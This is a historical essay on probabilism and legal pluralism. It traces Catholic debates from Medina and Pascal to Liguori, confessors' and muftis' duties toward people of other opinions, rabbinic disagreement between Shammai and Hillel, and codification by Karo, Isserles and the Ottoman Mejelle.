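The best-known critic of probabilism was the mathematician Blaise Pascal. He sided with the Jansenists, followers of the Flemish bishop Cornelius Jansen, who thought human nature too corrupt to be trusted with lenient rules. In 1653 Pope Innocent X condemned five propositions taken from Jansen's book. Two years later, theologians at Louvain, where Jansen had many supporters, condemned probabilism. Pascal brought the dispute to the general public in *The Provincial Letters* (1656).

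In the fifth and sixth letters, a narrator asks a friendly Jesuit to explain how his order's moralists reach their conclusions. The Jesuit proudly says that when two learned men disagree, a person can follow "the opinion which suits him best", even if it is the less probable and the less safe. He then shows how to get around inconvenient texts. The Gospel tells people to give alms out of their surplus, but Vázquez argued that anything a man saves to improve his position is not surplus, so even kings hardly ever have any. A pope had denied assassins the right to take refuge in churches, but the Jesuit defines an assassin as someone who kills for money, so a man who murders as a favour to a friend may still shelter there.

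Pascal's best argument is that, if the doctrine is right, two people can do the same thing, and the one who has never heard of the lenient author sins while the one who has read him does not. The narrator observes that God's law made people into transgressors, but that this doctrine makes nearly everyone innocent. Probabilists could accept most of this. They already held that a man who acts in doubt sins because he is willing to do wrong, while a man who does the same thing after taking good advice does not. But this defence works only if the second man was honestly looking for an answer, so it doesn't cover someone who reads until he finds the permission he wants.

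Their other replies were stronger. They said that Pascal had described a corruption of the doctrine, since an opinion had to be *solidly* probable, meaning that it could win the agreement of many prudent people. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, five or six theologians could make an opinion solidly probable, but only if they were notable for learning and prudence, had reached it independently rather than by copying others, and had left no serious objection unanswered. These conditions largely fix the problem of relying on a single scholar, because agreement is real evidence only when scholars reach it independently. Critics answered that it was still not hard to find five or six serious authors who supported a lax opinion. A confessor relying on manuals would also have had trouble telling which authors had reached their views independently.

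Probabilists also said that their opponents had no stable position. If people must follow the more probable opinion because it is less likely to lead them into sin, then by the same reasoning they should always follow the safest opinion, which reduces the risk further. Few Catholics outside the Jansenist party wanted this. The argument is clever but overstated, because a person can want to reduce the risk of sin and still care about other things.

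Finally, Pascal was unfair to single out the Jesuits, since Medina was a Dominican and Caramuel a Cistercian. Reinhardt adds that lenient confessors had a pastoral reason, since they believed sinners would confess more fully to a priest they trusted than to one they feared would refuse to absolve them.

### What the popes condemned

Alexander VII condemned the *Provincial Letters* in 1657. He also condemned 45 lax propositions, 28 in September 1665 and the rest in March 1666. *Denzinger EN 1980*, from the standard collection of Church documents, gives the texts. One proposition held that an opinion in a recent author's book is probable unless the Holy See is known to have rejected it, which was close to Bauny's view. Another excused everyone who travels on horseback from fasting, even if the journey is short or unnecessary. Because that proposition was so broad, the merchant could still argue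 that his ride was long and necessary.

Innocent XI condemned 65 more propositions in March 1679 as at least "scandalous and in practice pernicious". The third stated that people always act prudently when they rely on any probability, "however slight". Its condemnation ruled out laxism, the position in the bottom row of the table. Other propositions show that the literature had come to allow a man to kill a thief to save one gold coin, servants who think themselves underpaid to secretly take the difference from their masters, and someone to swear that he did not do a thing he did, provided he silently adds words that make the oath true.

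Pascal did not make up his examples. The 1679 list of condemned opinions includes the claim that hardly anyone, even a king, has a surplus to give away. It also includes a sentence about deliberately seeking occasions of sin that is almost identical to one the Jesuit in Pascal's book quotes from Bauny. Rome banned the book in 1657, then in 1679 condemned some of the opinions Pascal had attacked in it.

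The popes did not condemn Medina's rule itself. Henricus de Sancto Ignatio, a Carmelite opponent of probabilism, claimed in a chapter title of his *Ethica Amoris* (1709) that the decree of 1679 had overturned the doctrine's main foundations. But a probabilist who insisted on solid probability could accept every condemnation in the decree. Innocent disliked the doctrine, and in 1680 he encouraged Tirso González, a Spanish Jesuit who had written against it. But he ordered the head of the Jesuits only to let members of the order attack it freely in writing.

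In 1690 Alexander VIII also condemned the strictest system, the top row of the table. John Sinnich, an Irish theologian at Louvain, had taught that nobody may follow a lenient opinion, even if it is the most probable. Catholics could still hold any of the three systems between the strictest and the most lenient. *Catholic Moral Theology, 1550–1800* concludes that the papacy joined the reaction against laxity but took care to preserve several schools of thought. In 1679 Innocent had also forbidden theologians to censure one another over opinions that the Holy See had not yet judged.

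### Liguori's middle position

Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787), a Neapolitan priest and later a bishop, held each of the three permitted systems in turn. His teachers were probabiliorists, but after years of hearing confessions he came to think their system harmful, and he defended probabilism in treatises of 1749 and 1755. Around 1762 he moved to equiprobabilism, teaching that a person may follow the lenient opinion if it is as probable as the strict one, but not if the strict one is clearly and considerably more probable.

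On this view, the merchant must fast if the strict theologians' case is clearly stronger. If their advantage is slight or debatable, he may eat. Liguori therefore asked people to make only easy comparisons. This answers much of the complaint that ordinary people cannot rank opinions, and it stops them from relying on an author whom nearly everyone has refuted.

Probabilists have argued that Liguori never abandoned probabilism and only changed his wording to exclude the laxists. The Catholic Encyclopedia finds little practical difference between probabilism and his system, at least when the doubt is whether a law exists. If an opinion is usually no longer solidly probable once the case against it is clearly stronger, both systems will forbid the same acts.

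Liguori's followers and the probabilists also applied each other's principles to their own dispute. Opponents of probabilism said that a rule meant to give people certainty must itself be certain, and that a rule many theologians reject is at best probable. Probabilists replied that they could be certain of an argument even though others denied it. They added that most theologians were probabilists, so an equiprobabilist ought to accept probabilism as the more probable system. Equiprobabilists answered that the number of supporters doesn't matter once their arguments have failed. Both answers are reasonable, but both weaken the trust in authority that the systems depend on. If someone can be certain despite many learned opponents, it is harder to see why a few should be enough to make a law doubtful.

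An official reply of 1831 endorsed Liguori's works, and the Church canonised him in 1839 and made him a Doctor of the Church in 1871. Later moralists took such declarations to mean that he could make an opinion solidly probable by himself. The rule that one grave author is enough therefore survived for an author whom Rome had examined. Probabilism also recovered, and in 1911 the Catholic Encyclopedia reported that the vast majority of nineteenth-century theologians had accepted it, with equiprobabilism as its main rival.

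In the twentieth century the theologian Germain Grisez rejected the premise of the whole debate. In *Probabilism considered in its context*, an appendix to *Christian Moral Principles*, he argues that the systems make sense only if morality is a set of rules imposed by authorities, so that people are free wherever the rules run out. He compares laxism to letting a child go from one adult to another until somebody absent-mindedly says yes. For Grisez, moral norms are truths about what is good for people, and a person who looks for gaps in them has misunderstood their purpose. This is a good criticism of how probabilists thought about killing or lying, but it applies less well to fast days, which are rules an authority made.

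### Why did probabilism lose ground?

Probabilism was dominant around 1640 and disreputable by 1700. The fault was in one part of the doctrine, the single-author rule. It produced the results its critics described, as defenders such as Terill admitted, and later probabilists repaired it by asking for independent agreement and solid reasons. Historians have given several reasons for the decline. The traditional one is that the doctrine as a whole was bad, but a wholly bad doctrine would hardly have become the majority view again in the nineteenth century. Tutino also rejects the older picture of probabilism as a symptom of decadence.

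Another explanation is that the meaning of "probable" changed. Reinhardt quotes the historian Lorraine Daston, who says the word shifted from meaning an opinion backed by authority to meaning a degree of belief that matches the evidence. To readers who understand the word in the second way, Medina seems to be telling people to act on what is probably false. Faini (2021), in *Early Modern Uncertainty*, summarises Ethan Shagan's related argument that in the early seventeenth century influential writers on both sides of the Reformation came to base Christian belief on weighing evidence.

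The timing does not fit very well, however. Schuessler shows that scholastics were also developing the newer idea, and that it did not decide which side they took on probabilism. Martín de Esparza, a probabilist, and Miguel de Elizalde, an opponent, both analysed probability as what happens most of the time. Pascal had helped to found the mathematics of chance in 1654, but his narrator says that a probable opinion is no use to him and that he "must have certainty". The change in meaning probably did more to keep probabilism's reputation low afterwards than to defeat it in Pascal's day.

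Church politics explains the timing better. At a general meeting in 1656, the Dominicans urged all their members to drop probabilism, which their own theologians had invented and spread. This was three years after the condemnation of Jansen and the same year as Pascal's letters. The lax books had appeared by then, but there was no new argument that Medina's generation could not have thought of. The title of Tutino's chapter on the Roman reaction refers to anti-probabilist pressure, doctrinal ambiguity and institutional needs.

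The Jesuits were also divided over probabilism. Their head refused to let González publish his book in the 1670s. González himself became head of the order in 1687, with the pope's goodwill, but still did not publish the book until 1694. According to Reinhardt, who draws on the work of Jean-Pascal Gay, many Jesuits saw probabilism as part of their identity and as a way to calm anxious penitents. It also made obedience easier. A Jesuit who disagreed with a command could obey it in good conscience, because his superior's opinion was at least probable. González required people to follow the opinion they found more convincing, so a subordinate who disagreed would have to be persuaded before he could obey. Gay and Jean-Louis Quantin deny that probabilism was an early form of moral individualism, since in practice it mostly meant relying on a qualified theologian. But it could also work against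 the hierarchy. Medina, for example, allowed someone with a probable opinion to keep to it against a priest's command.

*The Debate on Probable Opinions in the Scholastic Tradition* (Schuessler, 2019) treats the controversy as a long argument about reasonable disagreement, especially about whether someone may act on a view he considers reasonable but weaker than the alternative. This description fits the theorists better than it fits the case collections, whose writers often cared more about whether an excuse was available than about whether a reasonable person could believe it.

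The evidence for all these explanations comes from books, decrees and the votes of religious orders. Priests could not reveal what they heard in confession, so nobody can compare the penitents of lenient and strict confessors, or say whether people behaved worse under probabilism.

### Where free choice was thought unsafe

Moderate probabilists always accepted that their rule had limits. Medina did not apply it when there was great risk to body or soul, and the condemnation of the first propositions on the 1679 list made some of the limits official.

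The first proposition concerned sacraments. A priest baptising a child may not use a liquid that a few theologians think acceptable when he has ordinary water to hand. The maxim about doubtful laws can free a sincere priest from guilt, but if those theologians are wrong, the child is still not baptised. The same reasoning covers a doctor choosing a treatment. It also covers the unbeliever in the fourth proposition, who relied on a less probable opinion to excuse his unbelief, because Catholics thought that even a good excuse would not secure his salvation.

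The rule did not cover debts, because someone else would bear the loss. If a man had certainly owed 100 ducats but was not sure whether he had paid, the prevailing view was that he must pay in proportion to the doubt, so perhaps 50. He could not claim that he started out free of any obligation, because the debt was certain and only the payment was in doubt. The Jewish plea of *kim li*, which let a defendant keep disputed money, was different because it applied when the law itself was uncertain.

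Innocent also condemned the view that a judge may decide a case by the less probable opinion. That would let the judge choose which party wins. Alexander had already condemned one possible result of such freedom, the view that a judge may take money to rule for one party when both have equally probable opinions on their side. The reasoning has some logic, since either ruling would be legitimate and the judge owes neither party a favorable one. But it would let judges sell their rulings wherever the law leaves them free to choose. Mamluk sultans had tried to prevent this by binding each judge to the dominant opinion of his school.

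Probabilism was therefore meant for cases in which the chooser risked only his own guilt, as the merchant on his horse does. Writers in the Spanish empire applied it beyond such cases. Schuessler reports that Juan de Solórzano Pereira, a judge in Peru, used probabilism to justify Spain's continued presence in the Americas. Diego de Avendaño, a Jesuit in Lima, used probabilistic arguments to discuss whether the enslavement of Africans was lawful, and reached no clear answer. In both cases a mistake would harm other people, who had no part in deciding which opinions counted as probable.

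## Must an adviser respect a ruling it thinks mistaken?

Suppose the merchant who rode all day in Lent trusted the lenient theologians, ate a meal and later went to confession. His priest agrees with the majority that he should have fasted. The merchant won't say he is sorry, because he thinks he did nothing wrong, and a priest may not absolve someone who refuses to repent of a mortal sin. The priest therefore has to decide whether to go by his own opinion or the merchant's.

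### The confessor who disagrees

Theologians discussed this problem long before Medina. In the thirteenth century, Godfrey of Fontaines wanted the confessor to send such a penitent to consult prudent men, and then allowed the confessor to absolve him even if the two still disagreed. Pierre de la Palu, in the fourteenth, allowed this only if the confessor was in doubt. Bartolomeo Fumo, in the sixteenth, thought a parish priest had to accept his parishioner's opinion when authorities were divided over whether a sin was mortal. He thought any other confessor who considered the sin mortal should refuse absolution, presumably because the penitent could go elsewhere.

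Domingo de Soto, a Dominican at Salamanca, rejected Fumo's distinction. He argued that a person who follows an opinion that approved authors accept as probable is excused from sin, even if the opinion is false. The priest therefore has no reason to withhold absolution for following it. He can also absolve the penitent without acting against his own conscience, because he can still think the opinion is wrong.

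Schuessler notes that some handbooks permitted priests to condone any probable opinion they thought appropriate for the penitent. Probabilists turned this permission into a duty. Reinhardt explains that Medina ranked a penitent's probable opinion above the confessor's own, even when the confessor's was more probable. Bauny held that refusing absolution in such a case was by its nature a mortal sin.

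Critics objected that the confessor would be approving what he believed to be sin. An anonymous Roman manual of 1727 called this incompatible with his role as a judge. Defenders answered that the confessor judges the state of the penitent's conscience and leaves disputed opinions to the pope. This is a good answer in the merchant's case because his meal is over, and the confessor only has to decide how guilty he was, which depends on what he reasonably believed.

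It is a bad answer when the penitent has not yet acted. In 1666 the Jesuit La Quintinye told the head of his order about a theology teacher who had absolved a nobleman. The nobleman had confessed that he was about to commit perjury to save a friend from a heavy fine, and nobody could persuade him that this was a sin. Being absolved beforehand let him go to court with an easy conscience. The absolution also stretched the doctrine, which called for good reasons or reputable authors, because the nobleman had only his firm belief.

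Other moralists set limits that would have excluded him. Martín de Azpilcueta, who wrote one of the most widely used manuals, told confessors to refuse absolution if they had a clear text or argument on their side and the penitent's opinion was doubtful. If the reasons on each side were about equal and the penitent could name a distinguished author, the confessor could absolve. Thomas Sanchez, though a probabilist, confined the duty to learned penitents. González wanted the priest to refuse absolution and instruct the penitent whenever he found the penitent's opinion less probable.

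The eighteenth-century Dominican Daniele Concina added that every Catholic who goes to confession has some opinion by which he expects absolution. If having one were enough, no priest could refuse anyone absolution. But González's stricter rule also has a difficulty, which Liguori illustrated with two priests who confess to each other. Each would have to make the other give up his opinions before absolving him, and also question him about the thousands of cases in which he guides other people. Liguori still let a priest refuse absolution to a penitent who clung to an evidently false opinion.

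Soto observed that a prudent priest who knew of a man's illicit contracts would often decline to hear his confession, but would absolve him if he happened to hear it. A duty to absolve may therefore only lead priests to refuse earlier, when they need not explain why.

The Jesuit Paul Laymann extended the principle from absolution to advice. He allowed a learned adviser to give an answer that others considered probable, if it suited the questioner better, even when the adviser was certain it was false. This goes much further than Soto, because a penitent already has his opinion when he comes to confession, while someone asking for advice will naturally assume that the adviser believes the answer.

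### Answering by the questioner's school

A Muslim jurist faces Laymann's problem when someone from another school asks him a question. Al-Qarafi thought the right answer depended on who was asking. Suraji, in *Ide Pluralistik dalam Pemberian Fatwa*, an Indonesian study of his views, uses his example of how much of the head a worshipper must wipe before prayer:

- If the questioner follows no school, the mufti gives the answer he himself finds best supported. A Maliki mufti will probably tell him to wipe the whole head.
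- A Shafi'i should hear that wiping part of it is enough, because that is al-Shafi'i's ruling.
- A questioner who is himself a qualified jurist should hear that he must work out the answer, and that his conclusion will be God's ruling for him.

If the mufti does not know the questioner's school, he should first ask where the person comes from. Suraji thinks al-Qarafi wanted to spare people rulings that set them against their own community.

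Al-Qarafi claimed a consensus that when a jurist reaches a conclusion by proper reasoning, it is God's ruling for him and for those who follow him. He thought a mufti who gave a Shafi'i the Maliki answer would violate this consensus. He also held that a mufti may not answer from evidence he considers weak. He reconciled the two positions by leaving the weighing of evidence to the founder of the questioner's school. For a Shafi'i, the evidence that matters is the evidence al-Shafi'i found strongest, and the mufti only reports al-Shafi'i's ruling.

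The opposite view is that a mufti must give the ruling he believes true, whoever asks. This position is clearly strong on the one-truth view, because a mufti who is fairly sure that God requires worshippers to wipe the whole head seems to mislead a Shafi'i by telling him that wiping part of it is enough. Many muftis took an intermediate position and gave the preferred ruling of their own school. This makes their answers predictable, but a Shafi'i's duties then depend on which mufti lives nearby.

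The muftis of Darul Uloom Deoband, a modern Hanafi seminary, come close to al-Qarafi's practice. In *If a person is Shafai, what should they think about Hanafi?*, they are also asked which ruling to follow when the two schools differ. They reply that each person should keep to his own school and may not follow the other without pressing need, and they do not try to win the Shafi'i over.

Hanafi muftis recommend other schools' rules to their own followers in matters of trade, as well as to the wives of missing men. According to guidance on IlmGate, a website of Islamic scholarship, trade has become so complex that muftis must adopt the most lenient rule from any of the four schools where hardship is widespread. Rashid Ahmad Gangohi told Thanawi to do this, and Thanawi did so in many of his opinions. A mufti who does this offers the outside rule as his own advice, so he needs a reason for recommending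 it.

Al-Qarafi was willing to relay other schools' rulings, but not one that contradicted a consensus, or one that contradicted a general legal principle, a clear text or an obvious analogy without stronger evidence to support it. In those cases he gave the answer he thought correct. He considered the Hanafi rule on neighbours' rights to buy land weak in this way, so he would presumably have told a Hanafi who asked about a neighbour's field that he had no claim. The adviser therefore still has to judge which rulings deserve this respect.

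When a Shafi'i asked al-Qarafi about pig's hair, al-Qarafi told him that Malik considered it pure and warned him that Malik's rules for washing came with that ruling. A mufti who relays a ruling should therefore say whose it is and what conditions come with it.

It is less clear whether the mufti must add that he disagrees. Al-Qarafi seems not to have required it, and he worried about confusing ordinary people. He even let them keep following their school on a point where its founder had broken one of the four limits. But naming the school makes it less necessary for the mufti to state his disagreement, because a questioner who hears "al-Shafi'i accepts this" rather than "this is allowed" has a reason to ask what the mufti himself thinks.

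### No censure where jurists disagree

The Quran tells believers to command right and forbid wrong. Taken without limits, this would oblige a Shafi'i to rebuke a Hanafi for drinking *nabidh*, the fermented drink that Abu Hanifa allowed, and the Hanafi could rebuke the Shafi'i for eating lizard. Jurists therefore adopted a maxim that there is no censure in matters of legitimate disagreement. Al-Ghazali, who used both examples, still leaned towards letting a Shafi'i rebuke another Shafi'i for drinking *nabidh*, because the drinker was breaking a rule he himself accepted.

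Al-Nawawi explained why the maxim holds under either theory of legal truth. If every qualified jurist is correct, there is nothing to censure. If only one is correct, nobody knows for certain which, and the one who errs has not sinned. The maxim forbids rebuke but still allows persuasion, since al-Nawawi also thought it good to advise someone gently to take a course that every jurist would accept.

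Al-Suyuti (died 1505) listed three exceptions. People may censure an opinion whose basis is very remote. A judge must apply his own doctrine once a case reaches him, so a Shafi'i judge could punish a Hanafi for drinking *nabidh*, though a Shafi'i neighbour was not supposed to scold him for it. Finally, someone whose own rights are at stake may object, such as a husband whose wife thinks she may drink *nabidh*.

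The first exception matters most, because someone has to decide when an opinion's basis is too remote. Ibn Taymiyya argued that a question is open only if no decisive text settles it, even if jurists dispute the answer, and that a jurist who rules against a clear text deserves correction, however eminent he is. But jurists also disagree about which texts are clear. Al-Qarafi held that nobody may reject a qualified jurist's conclusion unless stronger evidence contradicts it, but anyone who wants to reject it will usually think they have such evidence.

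In practice, people with power often decided which opinions were permissible. Ibn Taymiyya taught that a man who swears "if I do this, my wife is divorced" only to keep himself from doing it does not divorce her by breaking the oath. Most jurists considered this opinion impermissible, and in 1320 the Mamluk authorities jailed him for about five months for continuing to teach it. Egypt's divorce law of 1929 adopted much the same rule. The range of legitimate disagreement can change, and an opinion's opponents are poor judges of whether it falls within that range.

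The rabbis similarly disagreed about people who followed the House of Shammai after the law had been settled in favor of the House of Hillel. Sefaria's *Jewish Law and the Politics of Disagreement* gives three views from the Talmud. Rav Yehezkel accepted what such a person had done, Rav Joseph held that he had accomplished nothing, and Nahman bar Yitzhak held that he deserved death. Joseph's position is the most useful here because it separates validity from blame. A man can say a prayer in a way that does not count without doing anything wicked.

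### How the two Houses went on intermarrying

Withholding blame is not enough when one person's ruling affects another's marriage. Under Deuteronomy, the widow of a childless man must marry his brother unless the brother releases her in a ceremony called *halitzah*. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.4.8* gives a hard case. Reuven has two wives, Leah and Devorah, and dies childless. His brother Shimon is married to Leah's sister, Rachel. Shimon cannot marry Leah, because she is his wife's sister, but the Houses disagreed about whether he could marry Devorah.

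| What Devorah does | House of Shammai | House of Hillel |
|---|---|---|
| Marries Shimon | Permitted | Forbidden, and their child is a *mamzer*, who may not marry most other Jews |
| Marries an outsider without *halitzah* | Forbidden, but their child may marry other Jews | Permitted |

The Houses nevertheless went on intermarrying. According to the Mishnah, they also used each other's vessels, though they disagreed about which were ritually pure. In the Talmud, Resh Lakish, a third-century rabbi, explains the intermarriage by saying that the House of Shammai never acted on its rulings, so no forbidden marriages resulted. His colleague Yohanan insisted that it did act on them. As translated in Hadran's *Yevamot 14*, the Talmud explains that on Yohanan's view the House of Shammai "would inform" the House of Hillel, which would then withdraw from the match.

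A family from the House of Shammai had information that a family from the House of Hillel needed. Under its own law, the Shammai family had nothing to report, since Devorah's marriage to Shimon was proper and their son was a suitable husband. It still had to know the House of Hillel's rule and volunteer a fact that mattered only under that rule, which it thought mistaken. It did not have to agree with the rule or change its own marriages.

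The House of Hillel could then rely on silence. One early rabbi, Simeon, said that the Houses avoided marriages when a problem was certain but not when it was uncertain. This is puzzling, since the House of Hillel should also have avoided a match that might be forbidden. In Sefaria's translation, the Talmud takes the uncertain cases to be those where nobody had said anything. Because the House of Shammai always gave notice of a problem, a family that heard nothing could go ahead. This trust meant that only a few matches failed, and the House of Hillel did not have to investigate every family or avoid the other House altogether.

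The same text lists other disputes the arrangement had to cover, such as whether a man could betroth a woman with a tiny copper coin or needed at least a silver dinar. The Houses might therefore disagree about whether a woman was married at all. The text says they treated each other with affection, to fulfil the verse "Love truth and peace."

The Houses may have been less friendly than the story about giving notice suggests. My Jewish Learning's *Yevamot 14* attributes that story to the Talmud's late, unnamed editors and finds it at odds with the plain sense of the Mishnah, which says simply that neither House refrained from marrying into the other. In another rabbinic tradition, disciples of Shammai killed disciples of Hillel on the day of a contested vote. The notice story is therefore better evidence of what later rabbis thought cooperation required than of what the Houses did.

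The Talmud also mentions a different kind of disclosure. Rabbi Abbahu thought one could move a lamp on the Sabbath after its flame had gone out, and did so in the town of a rabbi who agreed. In Yohanan's town he left lamps alone, out of respect for Yohanan, who forbade moving them. Abbahu could follow Yohanan's ruling without believing it, but his servant saw him act differently in the two towns, so Abbahu told him why. Otherwise the servant might have thought that Abbahu had changed his mind or that the rule did not matter.

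Disclosure did not help Devorah's son, because the House of Hillel still would not marry him. Yohanan ben Nuri proposed to prevent such cases by having every widow in her position go through *halitzah* and marry someone else, which both Houses could have accepted. But as Hadran's *Yevamot 15* explains, Simeon ben Gamliel asked what would happen to women who had already remarried without the ceremony under the House of Hillel's rule. Requiring it now could turn their husbands against them.

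### Stating, recommending, helping and not blaming

Suppose a Maliki woman whose husband is missing asks a Hanafi mufti whether she may remarry, and he thinks the Maliki rule is wrong. He can still state the rule honestly if he attributes it to the Malikis, because "The Malikis would free you four years after the judge's search fails" is true whether or not he agrees with the rule.

If he recommends that she use the rule, he takes some responsibility for the choice. Al-Qarafi would let him recommend it, because he thought the Maliki ruling was God's law for a Maliki. A mufti who believes only one ruling is correct could recommend it because she is destitute, or because she has good reason to trust her own school. He needs a reason like these, and he must actually believe it. The only reasons Laymann's adviser has are that the answer is convenient and that other learned men accept it.

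The mufti might also help her by writing her petition or conducting the wedding. That help is his own act, and if her first husband comes home, the mufti will have contributed to the husband's loss. Catholic moralists drew fine distinctions about help, though usually help with acts that everyone agreed were sinful. Some let a servant walk his master's mistress to the house but not carry her there in a chair. People can also help without recommending, as a Hanafi judge does when he upholds a Hanbali judgment. Schuessler points out that probabilism made this possible in groups, because a member could join in a reasonable compromise even if he thought another plan was better supported.

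Finally, if she has already remarried, the mufti can decline to call her an adulteress. He only has to accept that she relied on a competent jurist in good faith, which is a smaller concession than recommending or conducting the marriage. The priest who absolves the merchant after his meal likewise withholds blame. But the teacher who absolved the nobleman before he lied in court also removed what might have been the last thing stopping him.

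## When did authorities replace choice with a single code?

A code gives everyone in a community the same answer, so nobody has to ask which school a questioner follows, and a litigant gains less by choosing his judge. But someone first has to pick that answer from the available opinions. Joseph Karo did so for Jewish law by counting how many authorities held each opinion. The Ottoman state favoured one school, and twentieth-century legislators took rules from several.

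### Two authorities out of three

Karo worked in Safed, in Ottoman Palestine. Davis counts twelve Jewish communities there, from places as far apart as Portugal and Hungary, in *The Reception of the "Shulḥan 'Arukh" and the Formation of Ashkenazic Jewish Identity* (2002). Karo complains in the introduction to his longest work, translated in Posen Library's *Bet Yosef (The House of Joseph)*, that the Torah has become like "an infinite number of Torahs". Writers copied their predecessors or contradicted them without saying so, and stated disputed rulings as if everyone agreed.

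Karo thought that nobody in his generation was fit to judge between the great medieval scholars by argument, and that trying would take too long anyway. He adopted a procedure instead:

1. Take three authorities: Isaac Alfasi (1013–1103), Maimonides (1138–1204) and Asher ben Jehiel (about 1250–1327). If two agree, the law follows them, unless most other sages disagree and people already practise the opposite.
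2. If one of the three did not address the question and the other two disagree, follow the majority of five other named authorities.
3. If none of the three addressed it, follow other well-known sages.

A community that already had a stricter custom had to keep it. Davis points out that Karo did not extend this rule to more lenient local customs, so his code set a minimum that communities could add to but not reduce.

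*Bet Yosef* gives the sources and the competing opinions. The *Shulhan Arukh* ("Set Table"), which Karo published in 1565, gives only the rulings. My Jewish Learning's *Caro's Codificatory Approach* explains that Karo thought a code needed both. A reader in a hurry could use the short book, and a scholar could check it against the long one.

Rulers from Castile to Poland were also collecting and publishing laws in the sixteenth century. Weinstein argues in *Jewish Modern Law and Legalism in a Global Age* that Karo was responding to legal changes in Europe and the Ottoman Empire. The timing fits this argument, but Karo himself cites only the confusion among Jewish authorities.

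The procedure limited Karo's own discretion, but the choice of the three authorities settled many questions in advance. Alfasi and Maimonides belonged to the Jewish world of Spain and North Africa, while Asher came from Germany and trained there before moving to Spain. Whenever Alfasi and Maimonides agreed, Asher's view could not change the result.

Counting question by question can also produce a result that all three authorities reject. Suppose a rite has three disputed steps, and Alfasi requires only the first, Maimonides only the second and Asher only the third. Two of the three consider each step unnecessary, so the majority count lets a person omit all the steps, but all three authorities would then call the rite void. Muslim jurists objected to combining rulings for the same reason. Karo's exception for established practice might prevent such an extreme result, but the count alone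 would not.

### Isserles adds the customs of Poland

Moses Isserles was well into a similar commentary in Kraków when he heard about *Bet Yosef*. He writes that he was horrified, because he thought his work had been for nothing, but he finished it anyway. In *Darkhe Moshe (The Ways of Moses)*, he objects that the law should follow later authorities over earlier ones, and notes that Alfasi himself had ruled this way. Alfasi, Karo's first authority, would therefore have rejected Karo's method. Isserles also complains that the method discards most of his region's customs, which rest on later authorities.

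Isserles's last objection is that Karo broke his own rule. In one section on civil law, for example, Karo followed Maimonides against both Alfasi and Asher. Isserles could catch this only because Karo had stated his rule publicly, and a scholar who decides each question by judgment is much harder to hold to account.

Isserles added notes to Karo's code rather than writing a rival one, and called them the *Mapah*, or tablecloth, for Karo's table. In the preface, translated in Posen Library's *Mapah (Tablecloth) to Shulḥan ‘arukh*, he worries that students of Karo will "imbibe his words without dissent". He therefore points out where other authorities disagree, and writes "This is the custom" where local practice differs. He lets a reader with enough learning judge for himself, but tells everyone else to keep to established custom. One book could thus serve two communities without letting ordinary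 readers choose between their customs.

The second community was less clearly defined. Isserles wrote for "these lands", by which he probably meant Poland, since Davis shows that elsewhere he contrasted them with Germany. But the title page advertised the customs of Germany too. Hayyim ben Bezalel, a rabbi in the German town of Friedberg, accused the printer of adding Germany to sell more copies. Even so, the code and its notes became standard for Ashkenazi Jews generally over the following century.

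Hayyim also disliked codes in general. According to Tobias and Derovan's *Ḥayyim ben Bezalel*, he thought codes led scholars to neglect the older authorities and allowed unlearned people to make disastrous mistakes. He had spent sixteen years on a similar work for his own use, and when a student secretly copied it, he destroyed the copy. He mocked Karo for calling himself unworthy to decide between great scholars and then doing so. He also criticised Isserles for relaxing rules when someone faced a large financial loss. His view was common among the scholars who had trained Poland's rabbis. My Jewish Learning's *Moshe (Moses) Isserles* reports that Jacob Pollack and Shalom Shakhna opposed all codes and would not even keep copies of their own answers.

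Isserles's cousin Solomon Luria objected to dividing the law by descent. If Spanish Jews follow Spanish authorities and French Jews follow French ones, he wrote, they must believe that "the Torah is inherited by families". Like Karo, Luria wanted one law for all Jews, but he thought it should come from the French and German tradition.

People could still sometimes choose their customs by changing communities. As a young rabbi, Karo told the Jews of Pleven, in what is now Bulgaria, that Ashkenazi immigrants could give up their stricter rules of slaughter because each family had joined the local community when it arrived. A 1549 rule in Istanbul let anyone register with any congregation, so a Jew there could change many of his customs by changing synagogues. A Latin Catholic can do much the same by transferring to an Eastern church, but the process is far more formal.

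### The Ottomans' official school

A Muslim ruler could restrict choice without writing a code by telling judges which school to follow. Across most of their empire, the Ottomans appointed Hanafi judges and required them to rule by the soundest Hanafi opinion. Judges of other schools still sat in some courts, including those in Cairo. Sabreen, in *Takhayyur*, cites evidence that in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Syria and Palestine, judges sent litigants to colleagues of other schools for relief they could not grant, such as ending a marriage. People also continued to pray according to their own schools and consult their own muftis.

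In the nineteenth century, Ottoman statesmen debated adopting the French civil code of 1804 but decided to write their own. Islamic Law Blog's *Madhhab as Law* (2023) describes the aim as a code compatible with European models that still respected Hanafi law. A commission produced the code, called the *Mejelle*, between 1869 and 1876. It covered contracts, property and court procedure, but not marriage or inheritance.

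*Continuity and Change of Traditional Islamic Law in Modern Times* (Makhlouf, 2023) explains that the drafters selected the Hanafi opinions that best met society's needs. Karo had counted scholars to avoid judging between opinions himself, but the Ottoman commission judged them openly and could prefer a minority Hanafi opinion if it was more useful. Article 1801 let the sultan order judges to follow a particular jurist on a particular question, and a judgment that ignored the order had no effect.

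Sabreen calls the *Mejelle* the first code based on cross-school selection, while the historian Samy Ayoub calls it a faithful synthesis of late Hanafi law. Makhlouf's account supports Ayoub more than Sabreen, since Makhlouf finds opinions from outside the Hanafi school only in individual cases.

Egypt, though still formally Ottoman, went further in 1883, when it opened new national courts with codes that relied heavily on French law. *Debating Sharīʿa in Egypt's National Courts* quotes the lawyer Iskandar Tuma, who complained in 1889 that under the old system a litigant could arrange for court employees to produce an administrative order that suited his case. Reformers hoped that fixed texts and independent judges would prevent this. Historians such as Wael Hallaq see the new codes as a break with Islamic law, while Khaled Fahmy sees more continuity, because rulers had always made some of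 the law. The article finds that Egyptian lawyers and journalists of the 1880s argued about how to apply Islamic law in the new courts, not about whether the courts were applying it.

Religious courts kept jurisdiction over marriage, and in Egypt they came to apply only Hanafi doctrine. This made their rulings more predictable, but it removed the judges who had once released deserted wives from their marriages. By favouring one school, the state helped create a hardship that its legislators later relieved by borrowing from other schools.

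### Legislators choose among the schools

The Ottoman Law of Family Rights was issued in 1917, when many soldiers were missing in the First World War. It kept many Hanafi rules but replaced some of the harshest. A missing man's wife could now be released from the marriage four years after the judge gave up hope of news, or one year after the fighters and prisoners came home if he had disappeared in war. The law also adopted the Maliki rule that arbitrators can end a marriage when a couple's quarrels are beyond repair. The government in Istanbul repealed the law in 1919, but courts in Syria, Lebanon and Palestine continued to use it.

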